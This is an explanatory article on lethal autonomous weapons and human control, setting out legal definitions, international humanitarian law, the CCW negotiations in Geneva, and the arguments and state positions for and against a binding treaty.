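# Autonomous weapons and human control after AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

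## What an autonomous weapon is and which rules already apply

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets on its own once a person has activated it. Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons system" (LAWS), and campaigners say "killer robot". Most of these weapons look like ordinary drones, missiles or guns rather than humanoid soldiers, and some contain no artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. In the years since, armies fighting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have adopted both drones with onboard targeting software, and programs that suggest targets to officers at headquarters. Public debate often treats the two as the same thing. The programs can influence who is killed but are not weapons, while the drones may or may not be autonomous weapons.

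### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in a strike the kill chain. Manuals divide it differently, but six steps cover most versions. A person or machine has to find an object, identify it (as a tank or a tractor, say), select it from among the objects found, decide that attacking it is lawful and worth doing, engage it, and then assess what the strike did.

Machines can help with nearly all of this. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military software, describes platforms that combine satellite, radar and acoustic data to find objects, and image-recognition models that pick out soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds. It also lists damage assessment among the tasks that software may perform in a fully autonomous aircraft.

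The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the laws of war, maintains that a human always decides whether to launch a weapon. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a narrower role for the machine, whose sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radio emissions. A strike follows when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. On this account, a human still makes the decision, but does so before anyone has found a target.

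Three cases show the difference. In the first, a pilot flies a small attack drone by video, sees a tank and marks it on the screen. Target-lock software then keeps the drone heading for that tank, even if jamming (a stronger radio signal that drowns out the control link) cuts the pilot off. In the second, a commander draws a box on a map, sets a target type such as "air-defence radar", and launches a drone that searches the box and attacks whatever matches. In the third, software ranks a list of suggested targets, an officer reads and approves it, and a separate crew carries out the strikes.

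| Step | Drone with target lock | Drone on area search | Officer approving a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Pilot, on the video feed | Onboard sensors | Software, from surveillance data |
| Identify | Pilot | Onboard software | Software, plus any checking by the officer |
| Select | Pilot | Onboard software | Software proposes, officer approves |
| Decide | Pilot, with the target in view | Commander, at launch, with no target yet in view | Officer, at each approval |
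| Engage | Software steers the final stretch | The drone, with no further command | A crew with a separate weapon |
| Assess | People, through another camera | People, if another sensor covers the area | Analysts, with or without software |

Only the drone on area search is an autonomous weapon under the ordinary definition. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, and adds that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not make a weapon autonomous. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, similarly classifies a weapon that homes in on a target an operator has selected as "semi-autonomous".

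The commander of the area-search drone names a type of target, which neither American nor international drafters treat as choosing the target. The Department of Defense lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not qualify because it is a class. The group of government experts that meets in Geneva took the same view in its negotiating draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), under which a weapon can still be autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets. The group's chair also read the definition agreed in September 2026 that way, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

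The officer's software cannot engage a target, so the ICRC excludes it from its definition as a "decision support system". This classification does not imply that either kind of system is safer. Wood and colleagues argue that programs that recommend targets let people offload the morally and legally weighty task of choosing whom to attack, and they think autonomous weapons may be less prone to this problem.

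The line is not always sharp. If a drone's lock slips from the tank to a truck beside it, the drone has malfunctioned, and the Pentagon would call the result an unintended engagement. But a drone designed to pick a new target after losing the first is an autonomous weapon in that mode. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, describes a harder case: a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, the directive does not settle whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

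### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify weapons by where the human stands in relation to this chain. A weapon with a person "in the loop" attacks only after someone has approved the target. A weapon with a person "on the loop" attacks unless someone stops it. When people are "out of the loop", nobody can or will step in after launch. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" with the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. An operator must be able to halt weapons in the second category "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

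The labels mislead because people treat them as descriptions of a weapon, when they describe how it is used. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target, which, as Just Security points out, puts the human in the loop. A change of orders or settings could move the same drone from one label to the other, and the change would not be visible from outside.

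The labels also don't measure how much the person knows. A pilot who marks a tank and an officer who approves the fortieth target on a list are both in the loop. A supervisor on the loop has little control if the weapon fires faster than they can react, or if jamming has cut the link needed to send a stop command.

The meaning of "in the loop" varies even within the US defence department. In the targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026, it refers to systems in which "a human initiates actions", according to Bloomberg journalists who read the doctrine and whose report appeared in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine foresees a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor. A Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions are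 critical. The phrase is not a formal requirement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis written before the 2023 revision, noted that it never appears in the department's directive on autonomous weapons. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported, but no replacement had come to light by early December.

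### Autonomy before AI

These definitions don't mention AI, and armed forces have long used weapons that fit them. Many warships carry rapid-fire guns, known as close-in weapon systems, that track and shoot down incoming missiles. A sailor switches the system on and can cancel an engagement, but does not select each missile. The Israeli Harpy has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, which, according to Just Security, arguably made it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. It is similar to the area-search drone described above and has a very simple target profile, a transmitting radar.

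Mines are the oldest weapons of this kind. A mine that explodes on contact has a sensor and a target profile of sorts (anything heavy enough), and it needs no human intervention after someone lays it, so the ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon's directive excludes them. States agreed rules for sea mines as early as 1907, in a convention on automatic contact mines. Some of these rules required mines to be designed to become harmless once their user had lost control of them.

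According to the ICRC, today's autonomous weapons mostly attack missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Soldiers have operated autonomous weapons within tight limits like these for decades. Armies used mines with far fewer limits, and the harm to civilians was bad enough that most states banned one type outright. The record of older weapons therefore gives some support to each side of the present dispute. The ICRC now worries that the use of autonomous weapons is spreading to more kinds of targets and places.

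### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, and governments reaffirmed this in Geneva in 2019. IHL places duties on people and on the parties to a conflict, never on machines. Three of its rules matter most.

*Distinction* means that attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may target only combatants and military objectives. An object becomes a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A tank remains a military objective because of its nature, but an object that qualifies through its use can lose that status. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes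 a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. An enemy may lawfully attack the bus while it carries soldiers, but afterwards it is protected again, even though it looks the same. A drone launched while the bus was carrying soldiers, with buses in its target profile, could strike it after it had returned to civilian use.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law gives no formula for comparing the two, so a commander has to weigh them case by case. Suppose a commander sends area-search drones against enemy radars to clear the way for an air raid. The ICRC accepts that the value of hitting each radar may be judged in light of the whole raid. But the harm depends on where the radar is when it starts transmitting. Hitting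 a radar in an empty field may harm no civilians, while hitting an equally valuable one beside a block of flats might be unlawful with that weapon. The commander therefore has to judge proportionality at launch, for every place in the search area where a radar could turn up.

The rule on *precautions* requires attackers to verify the target, choose the weapon and method that spare civilians most, warn civilians when circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. They must do what is feasible, meaning what is practicable in the circumstances, including military needs. For example, a commander who wants to destroy a vehicle in a town might have two drones, one that its pilot can steer away at the last moment and one that nobody can recall. If the first could destroy the vehicle, the rule may require the commander to use it, according to the ICRC's interpretation.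 It is less clear what the rule requires if jamming has made the first drone useless, and much of the military argument for autonomy is based on that situation.

All three rules depend on facts that can change between launch and strike. The ICRC therefore concludes that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied, at that moment, that every strike it could make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. This conclusion treats activation as the start of the attack. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, so its reading is influential but not settled law. Few would contest that the commander's judgement becomes easier when the area is smaller and the flight is shorter.

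### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break international law. For the area-search drone, reviewers would want to know how reliably it recognises its target type, what else could trigger it, and how it behaves in fog or when the enemy sets out decoys. The ICRC holds that states must repeat the review after any change that alters how the weapon selects or engages targets. That would include new behaviour the software has learned. The standard is demanding for drones whose makers update them often.

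The duty applies to the vast majority of states, which are party to the protocol. The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* notes that some other states also conduct reviews. The United States, which never ratified the protocol, is one of them. But Article 36 does not specify how to carry out a review, according to the ICRC's guide to the subject, and it does not require states to publish the result. Outsiders therefore rarely learn what a state tested or concluded.

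### The convention where states negotiate

Talks on whether to add to these rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its main text deals with general matters such as scope, and separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can decline the rest, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that chose to accept it.

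The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes without a vote if nobody objects. Individual countries can therefore block what many others support, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews explains. Defenders of consensus usually argue that rules on weapons achieve little if the main military powers stay outside, and that consensus keeps those powers in the talks.

The convention's record is mixed. In 1995 its parties agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them, a success the ICRC cites as a model. The parties restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most states still thought them too weak. In 1997 those states concluded a full ban on anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty, where no single government could block it. The United States, Russia and China did not join that treaty.

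The parties held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. The group is open to every party, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that states outside the convention, international bodies and non-governmental organisations may also attend. The group too works by consensus, and its 2020 session ended without an agreed substantive report. In September 2026 it adopted a non-binding "set of elements of an instrument", and in November the parties extended its work through 2028. They have not yet decided whether any instrument will be legally binding.

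## The case for a treaty that keeps weapons under human control

Supporters of a binding treaty start from the ICRC's reading of the law, under which a commander must answer for every strike an area-search drone could make, even though the commander does not know what it will hit. The ICRC argues that nobody can do this unless the drone's possible strikes are few, and in its December 2025 position paper it asks states to agree on limits that would keep them few.

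Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules of some kind in its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Austria was an early supporter. In 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing negotiations on a treaty to keep the selection and engagement of targets under meaningful human control. At one of the Geneva meetings, it also argued with Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland for human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*.

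The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called machines that kill without human intervention "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", as CUAS Hub's *UN leader calls for ban on lethal autonomous weapons* reported. In August 2026 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for negotiations to begin. They warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", which they defined as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". But ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* pointed out that the appeal did not ask for a blanket ban. Under the ICRC's proposal, navies could keep the guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

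### Two bans and a set of limits

In 2021, the ICRC first proposed banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricting how armies may use the rest.

One proposed ban covers unpredictable weapons, whose workings and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC likens using one to "blind firing". It considers these weapons already unlawful, because international humanitarian law forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective. It wants a treaty to put this beyond dispute.

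It is not clear how many weapons this would cover. The ICRC's best example is software that keeps learning after launch, so that the weapon may strike in circumstances its user did not foresee. But the ICRC also lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely to be unpredictable, without saying that the learning must continue after launch. Most software that recognises tanks in camera images is built with machine learning, even if its makers stop it from learning further before they ship it. Most drones that find their targets by camera would therefore be covered if machine learning of any kind counts, but few would be if the software must keep learning after launch.

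The other ban covers weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed wording would prohibit any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which resembles the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC's main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds and often depends on what the person intends. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder a rifle and fire. Governments disagree even about the white flag, which France and Belgium regard as surrender and the United States and Canada regard as a request to talk. IHL also protects wounded soldiers, who may lie unconscious or move towards the enemy's lines to get help. The ICRC adds that if an army released a swarm that could not recognise such people, it might violate the rule against denying quarter, which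 forbids fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would only rule out autonomous weapons whose target profile represents a person. It would still allow a drone that targets tanks, even though the drone will usually kill the crews, much as existing treaties allow anti-vehicle mines.

All other autonomous weapons would fall under the second tier. Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would limit the area a weapon covers, the time it stays active and the number of attacks it can make. Where feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Otherwise, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

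The ICRC suggests no figures for these limits, but states have agreed on figures for other weapons. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a munition from its ban only if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object, and meets other conditions. The ICRC's limit concerning civilians would probably restrict armies the most. It would rule out area search in an inhabited town, even against a column of tanks parked in the street.

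### Why a bus could not be a target

The ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, because other objects can lose their military status without any change a sensor could detect. A bus that carried soldiers loses that status when it goes back to ordinary service, but its shape, size and heat stay the same, and a target profile can contain only what sensors measure. A pilot who had watched the soldiers get off would have to hold fire, while a drone already searching for buses would attack.

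Tanks, missiles, military radars and warships are military by nature, so a commander's judgement about them is much less likely to become outdated before the strike. They are also harder to confuse with civilian objects. In the ICRC's example, a merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine, but a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a tank crew can still surrender.

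This rule would have a military drawback. A force might move its troops in buses and utility trucks because the rule would bar the enemy's area-search drones from attacking them. Supporters can answer that a person could still select the trucks for attack, for instance a pilot who marks one and lets target lock guide the drone over the last stretch. This answer is weaker where jamming keeps the pilot from seeing the truck.

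The draft before the expert group in August 2026 did not limit targets to objects that are military by nature or ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC asked states to add both rules.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The campaign's best-known demand is more abstract than the ICRC's limits and began with a dispute about British policy. In March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". The British campaign group Article 36 compared this promise with a doctrine note that the defence ministry had issued in 2011. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would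 be "entirely legal" if the system assessed the principles of IHL appropriately.

The promise and the note are compatible if "human control" means only that someone has set the limits of the mission. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that someone always sets such limits, so this definition excludes nothing. The group asked instead for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need enough information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and the reason an object was flagged as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

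As the phrase spread, people often dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the shortened phrase could refer to control over weapons, over their critical functions or over attacks. A general who has tested a drone and written the rules for its use, for example, has some control over the weapon but may know nothing about any particular attack.

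Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, filled in the idea in a briefing for diplomats. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, began from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not control the attack in any substantive sense. From these they derived four elements:

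- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context
- timely human action, and the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard.

The word "meaningful", they explained, mainly signals that governments still have to settle how much of each is enough.

Roff and Moyes also saw that the demand could weaken if a commander may treat a whole day of strikes across a province as one "attack", because a single approval in the morning would then count as control over all of them. They therefore wanted control at the tactical level, and would not let a weapon move from one attack to the next without a human order. But they conceded that the law sets no explicit limit on how far apart in space or time the targets of one attack may be. The ICRC has since proposed a stricter reading, under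 which a weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a target.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought designers and policy-makers still lacked a theory of what control is. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they borrowed one from the debate on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends both conditions to people who act through machines.

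Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A correct result does not meet the condition unless the system would have behaved differently if those facts had been different. They illustrate this with image software trained to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted the pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. The software was tracking the background and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

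The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

The commander of the area-search drone that looks for air-defence radars wants to blind the enemy's air defences without excessive harm to civilians. If the drone homes in on a certain radio signal, it will attack a radar in an empty field, as the commander intends. To test whether it tracks the commander's reasons, suppose instead that the radar stands beside a block of flats, or that the signal comes from a civilian transmitter. If the drone would still strike, it does not track those reasons in those conditions. Better sensors might help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow for simplifying the surroundings,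 as a city might do by giving self-driving cars a lane without cyclists. A crude drone may track well enough over desert with no flats or civilian transmitters. The ICRC's limits on area, time and the presence of civilians would work in the same way.

The drone might pass that test and still fail on tracing. Suppose its programmers know that it confuses two kinds of transmitter, but assume that whoever launches it is responsible. The commander accepts that responsibility but, for lack of training, believes the drone never makes this mistake. Everyone has acted in good faith, yet no one both understands the drone's limits and feels answerable for what it does.

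Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require anyone to be watching when the drone strikes, unlike critics who insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. On their account, a commander who knows that a drone cannot tell civilians from combatants, but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, still has meaningful control over it, which campaigners may not welcome. This kind of control establishes who is to blame for an attack but does not ensure that the attack is lawful.

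Critics consider human control too vague a concept to legislate. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* states that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition. The Delft account does not fully answer this criticism, because it leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC proposed that the principle of human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the treaty never names it as a requirement. This would avoid the problem of definition, because commanders can obey treaty limits on area or flight time without a theory of control.

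### The argument from dignity

Many supporters of a treaty would object to machines that hunt people even if the machines made no mistakes. The Holy See, among others, holds that it is wrong in principle to let a machine, however advanced, decide whether to take a human life. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this objection more precise in *Robots and respect* (2016). He granted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had allowed. But he argued that combatants owe their enemies a basic respect even in war, and that a weapon that selects people by itself either fails to express that respect or expresses contempt.

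*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, called the contrast with accepted weapons illusory. Artillery shows why this is a serious objection. A crew firing at map coordinates ten kilometres away may kill a soldier whom none of them saw or thought about as an individual, yet few people regard artillery as an affront to dignity.

Defenders of the argument can reply that someone judged that enemy soldiers were at those coordinates when the crew fired, while nobody makes such a judgement about the person a drone finds an hour after launch. But the drone's commander also had some view about who would be in the area, so the difference is one of degree. Defenders could instead grant the comparison and conclude that some accepted weapons are also wrong, but this would commit them to a much larger reform than the treaty they want.

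The argument from dignity also fits imperfectly with the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. If death by algorithm violates a soldier's dignity, it is hard to see why that dignity matters less when the soldier is inside a tank. The ICRC's December 2025 paper sets ethical concerns aside and defends the ban mainly through the law on surrender, wounds and civilian status. Governments can accept that defence with fewer philosophical commitments, but it depends more on the state of technology. If software learned to recognise surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, the legal argument would weaken but the argument from dignity would not.

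### Who answers for the deaths

The best-known argument about responsibility also comes from Sparrow (2007). *Killer Robots* imagines an aircraft directed by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow argues that neither the people who designed or programmed the system, nor the officer who ordered its use, nor the machine itself could fairly be held responsible. Because a just war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

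The usual objection is that commanders already answer for weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells. The law judges the officer who fired the shell by what that officer knew and intended at the time. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle responsibility for autonomous weapons too. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, by a kind of "blank check". The objection is especially strong for the weapons that armies are likely to field soon. A drone that matches radio signals to a profile is a tool, unlike Sparrow's aircraft, which acts on reasons of its own. Even Roff and Moyes, who favour new rules, say that existing law on command responsibility can work if people treat these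 weapons as tools.

Treaty supporters reply that a commander can foresee less when using an area-search drone than when firing a shell. An artillery officer chooses a place and the shell lands there within a minute or two, whereas the drone's commander chooses a type of object and an area, and the strike may come much later. The less a commander can foresee, the harder it is to blame the commander fairly for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a related point in response to the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that NATO's targeting procedures keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control. Before a launch, a general would have to weigh the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the need for supervision, the means of switching it off, the risk that the enemy will tamper with its software and the training of its operators. Making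 the general responsible for these judgments does not make the general able to make them well. Likewise, a minister who signs a blank check makes it easy to say whom to punish, but gives nobody more power to prevent a wrongful strike. Punishing a person who had no real control may also be unfair, and courts may hesitate to convict.

On balance, Sparrow's argument does not justify a ban on every autonomous weapon. If a commander understands a drone and sends it for twenty minutes over an area without civilians, there is no responsibility gap. If it goes wrong, people can ask who tested it and who chose the area. The gap widens as the software becomes more opaque and the mission longer. This supports the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons and limits on the rest. *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' statement to the expert group, similarly maintains that accountability requires meaningful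 human control.

### Spread to armed groups and police

The third argument is that these weapons could spread beyond the armies that use them first. The ICRC warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse weapons that target people, and that criminals or terrorists may use them too. It also expects pressure to use them in policing. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires when a person matches a profile would probably not meet that standard.

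Armed groups and criminals do not sign treaties, and anyone can buy small drones, cameras and image-recognition software. A ban might therefore restrain only the governments least likely to misuse the weapons. The main military powers might also stay out.

Supporters answer that a treaty can influence those who never join it. Article 36 expects a ban to stigmatize these weapons, making even states outside it less likely to develop and deploy them. The ICRC cites the steep fall in mine victims since the 1997 treaty, which some major powers never joined. It also admits that anti-personnel mines have not disappeared, because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do. Stop Killer Robots wants willing states to go ahead even if others refuse. It points to a CCW clause under which a majority of the parties, 65 or more, can have a negotiating conference called.

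The example of mines only partly supports this case. Mines come from factories, and a government can destroy its stocks. Targeting software can be copied by anyone, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a drone contains it. A treaty could still deprive armed groups of tested military systems, which they might otherwise capture, buy or receive from a friendly state. Systems they built themselves would often be less reliable, though not necessarily less dangerous to civilians.

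The ICRC observes that bans have worked best when states agreed on them before armies fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers and, in 1868, certain exploding bullets. It is too late to do this for autonomous weapons in general, because armies already use them. But the ICRC says that armies now use them against objects rather than people, so states could still ban their use against people before it starts.

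A CCW protocol on the use of these weapons in war would not directly bind police forces, because the CCW covers armed conflict and does not apply to riots or similar disturbances. The ICRC's draft wording would also prohibit states, "in all circumstances", from developing weapons that target people. Police forces could then not buy them from manufacturers in any state that had accepted and enforced the ban.

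## The case that existing law is enough

The governments that oppose a binding treaty accept that the law of armed conflict governs autonomous weapons. Their best argument is that, on the ICRC's own reading of that law, a commander must be satisfied that every strike a drone could make would be lawful, so sending a drone to hunt for buses over a busy town would already be illegal. A treaty restating that rule would change nothing, and a stricter one would prohibit some attacks that are lawful today.

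Suppose an enemy tank column is parked beside a family's farmhouse. The proportionality rule may allow an attack on the column if the expected harm to the family is not excessive. But the treaty the ICRC proposes would keep autonomous weapons out of any place where civilians are present, so the commander could not send a drone that searches the area for targets. The commander might shell the column instead, which the treaty would not restrict and which could put the family in more danger.

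Treaty supporters answer that governments agree on the rules but not on how to apply them. Lawyers dispute when an attack begins, for instance, so two armies could launch identical drones over similar towns and reach opposite conclusions about whether the launch was legal. Austria warned in September 2026 that differing national interpretations could undermine international law, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Agreed guidance could remove some of these differences without a treaty, but a government could ignore the guidance without breaking any legal obligation.

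### Why governments object

The United States prefers the word "judgement" to "control". It holds that an officer who studies an area, picks a suitable drone and launches it has exercised judgement, even if nobody can steer the drone afterwards. Just Security notes that in 2016 the American mission to the UN described this standard as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where a weapon operates. A warship's gun may have only seconds to stop a missile over open sea, so making a sailor approve each shot would endanger the crew and protect no civilians. A drone searching a town has more time and could harm far more people. Supporters of the ICRC's proposal can reply that it already allows for this, since it limits targets and places and does not prescribe one level of supervision for every weapon.

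In September the American delegate asked for more work on how existing law applies and on when states should review a weapon they have modified, and suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. The delegate thereby conceded that the law needs explaining, but not that it needs additions. The United States also has a strategic motive, since some American defence leaders have said that the country may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

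Russia also sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, but it objects less to the word "control". Its delegate called human control important for obeying the law, then said that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods". Armies organise command differently, and few governments would want to disclose how they operate their weapons. But if each state decides what counts as control, nobody else can show that a state has too little. An army that sent a drone to search a whole province could say it was in control because it had set the limits of the mission. The campaign group Article 36 made the same objection to the British promise of 2013.

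India worries more about the effect on technology. Its delegate asked states not to stigmatise emerging technologies or impede legitimate research, and noted that countries face different security conditions. Software that recognises tanks has much in common with software that counts cattle or inspects power lines, and broad controls could hurt a country that is still building its industry. Careful drafting could meet much of this objection. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers weapons designed to blind people permanently, and surgeons and factories still use lasers. Drafting could not remove India's security concern, because a rival might stay outside the treaty. India did call the elements agreed in September a strong foundation, and wanted the group to keep deliberating.

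Türkiye, which exports armed drones, made the most detailed reservations. According to a United Nations transcript, it told the expert group that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Few treaty supporters ask for constant control, and the ICRC would require supervision only where feasible. They and Türkiye disagree mainly about binding limits, since Türkiye says the group's work should never become the basis for a binding instrument. Türkiye also said it does not read the text as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. That reading would make it harder for outsiders to check what a drone's software does.

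In statements to the Geneva meetings during the 2010s, Israel's delegates argued that people exercise judgement when they design, program, test and approve a weapon, as well as when they decide to use it. In their view, a machine that does what people programmed it to do makes no decisions of its own. This fairly describes a drone that matches radio signals to a profile. But the programmers cannot know whether there is a family in a farmhouse in the search area, so their judgement cannot replace that of the commander who chooses the area.

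"Existing law" also differs from one state to another. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the most detailed modern rules on attacks and the duty to review new weapons. Many of its rules bind every state as custom, but governments disagree about which ones. Türkiye said that accepting the word "must" in the group's text did not mean it regarded those rules as settled custom. A state can therefore say that existing law is enough while rejecting rules that other states consider part of it.

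### What China would ban

China has supported a ban since 2018, when its delegates backed prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development. But it defines these weapons very narrowly. Its working paper for the expert group that year listed five characteristics, and a second paper in 2022 used the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The table compares the list with a drone that searches an area for air-defence radars.

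| Characteristic | Does the area-search drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguably, unless setting the area and target type counts as control |
| No termination: nobody can stop it once it has started | Only if it has no stop command, or jamming blocks the command |
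| Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets | No, because it attacks only what matches its target profile |
| Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and exceeds human expectations | No, if its makers stop it from learning before launch |

Most readers have understood the list to mean that a weapon must have all five characteristics. On that reading, the ban would cover almost nothing. It would not even cover a contact mine, which doesn't learn. An army would also have little use for a weapon that did qualify, since nobody could stop it from attacking the army's own troops. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call the criteria technologically and logically implausible in *Meaningful Human Command*, a paper on how soldiers work with robots.

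The 2022 paper also described "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which stay under human control, comply with the law of armed conflict and can be suspended by people at any time. An area-search drone that has lost its radio link would not be unacceptable, because it does not learn, but it would not be acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. If China treated the criteria for acceptable weapons as binding, its position would in this respect be stricter than the ICRC's. If it agreed only to prohibit unacceptable weapons, it could support a ban and keep every weapon it is likely to want. In a short statement in September 2026, China supported the continued development of rules but did not specify which weapons they should cover.

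### How the Pentagon reviews a weapon

The American case depends on national procedures that make commanders and manufacturers follow the law. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not define its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for not clarifying it.

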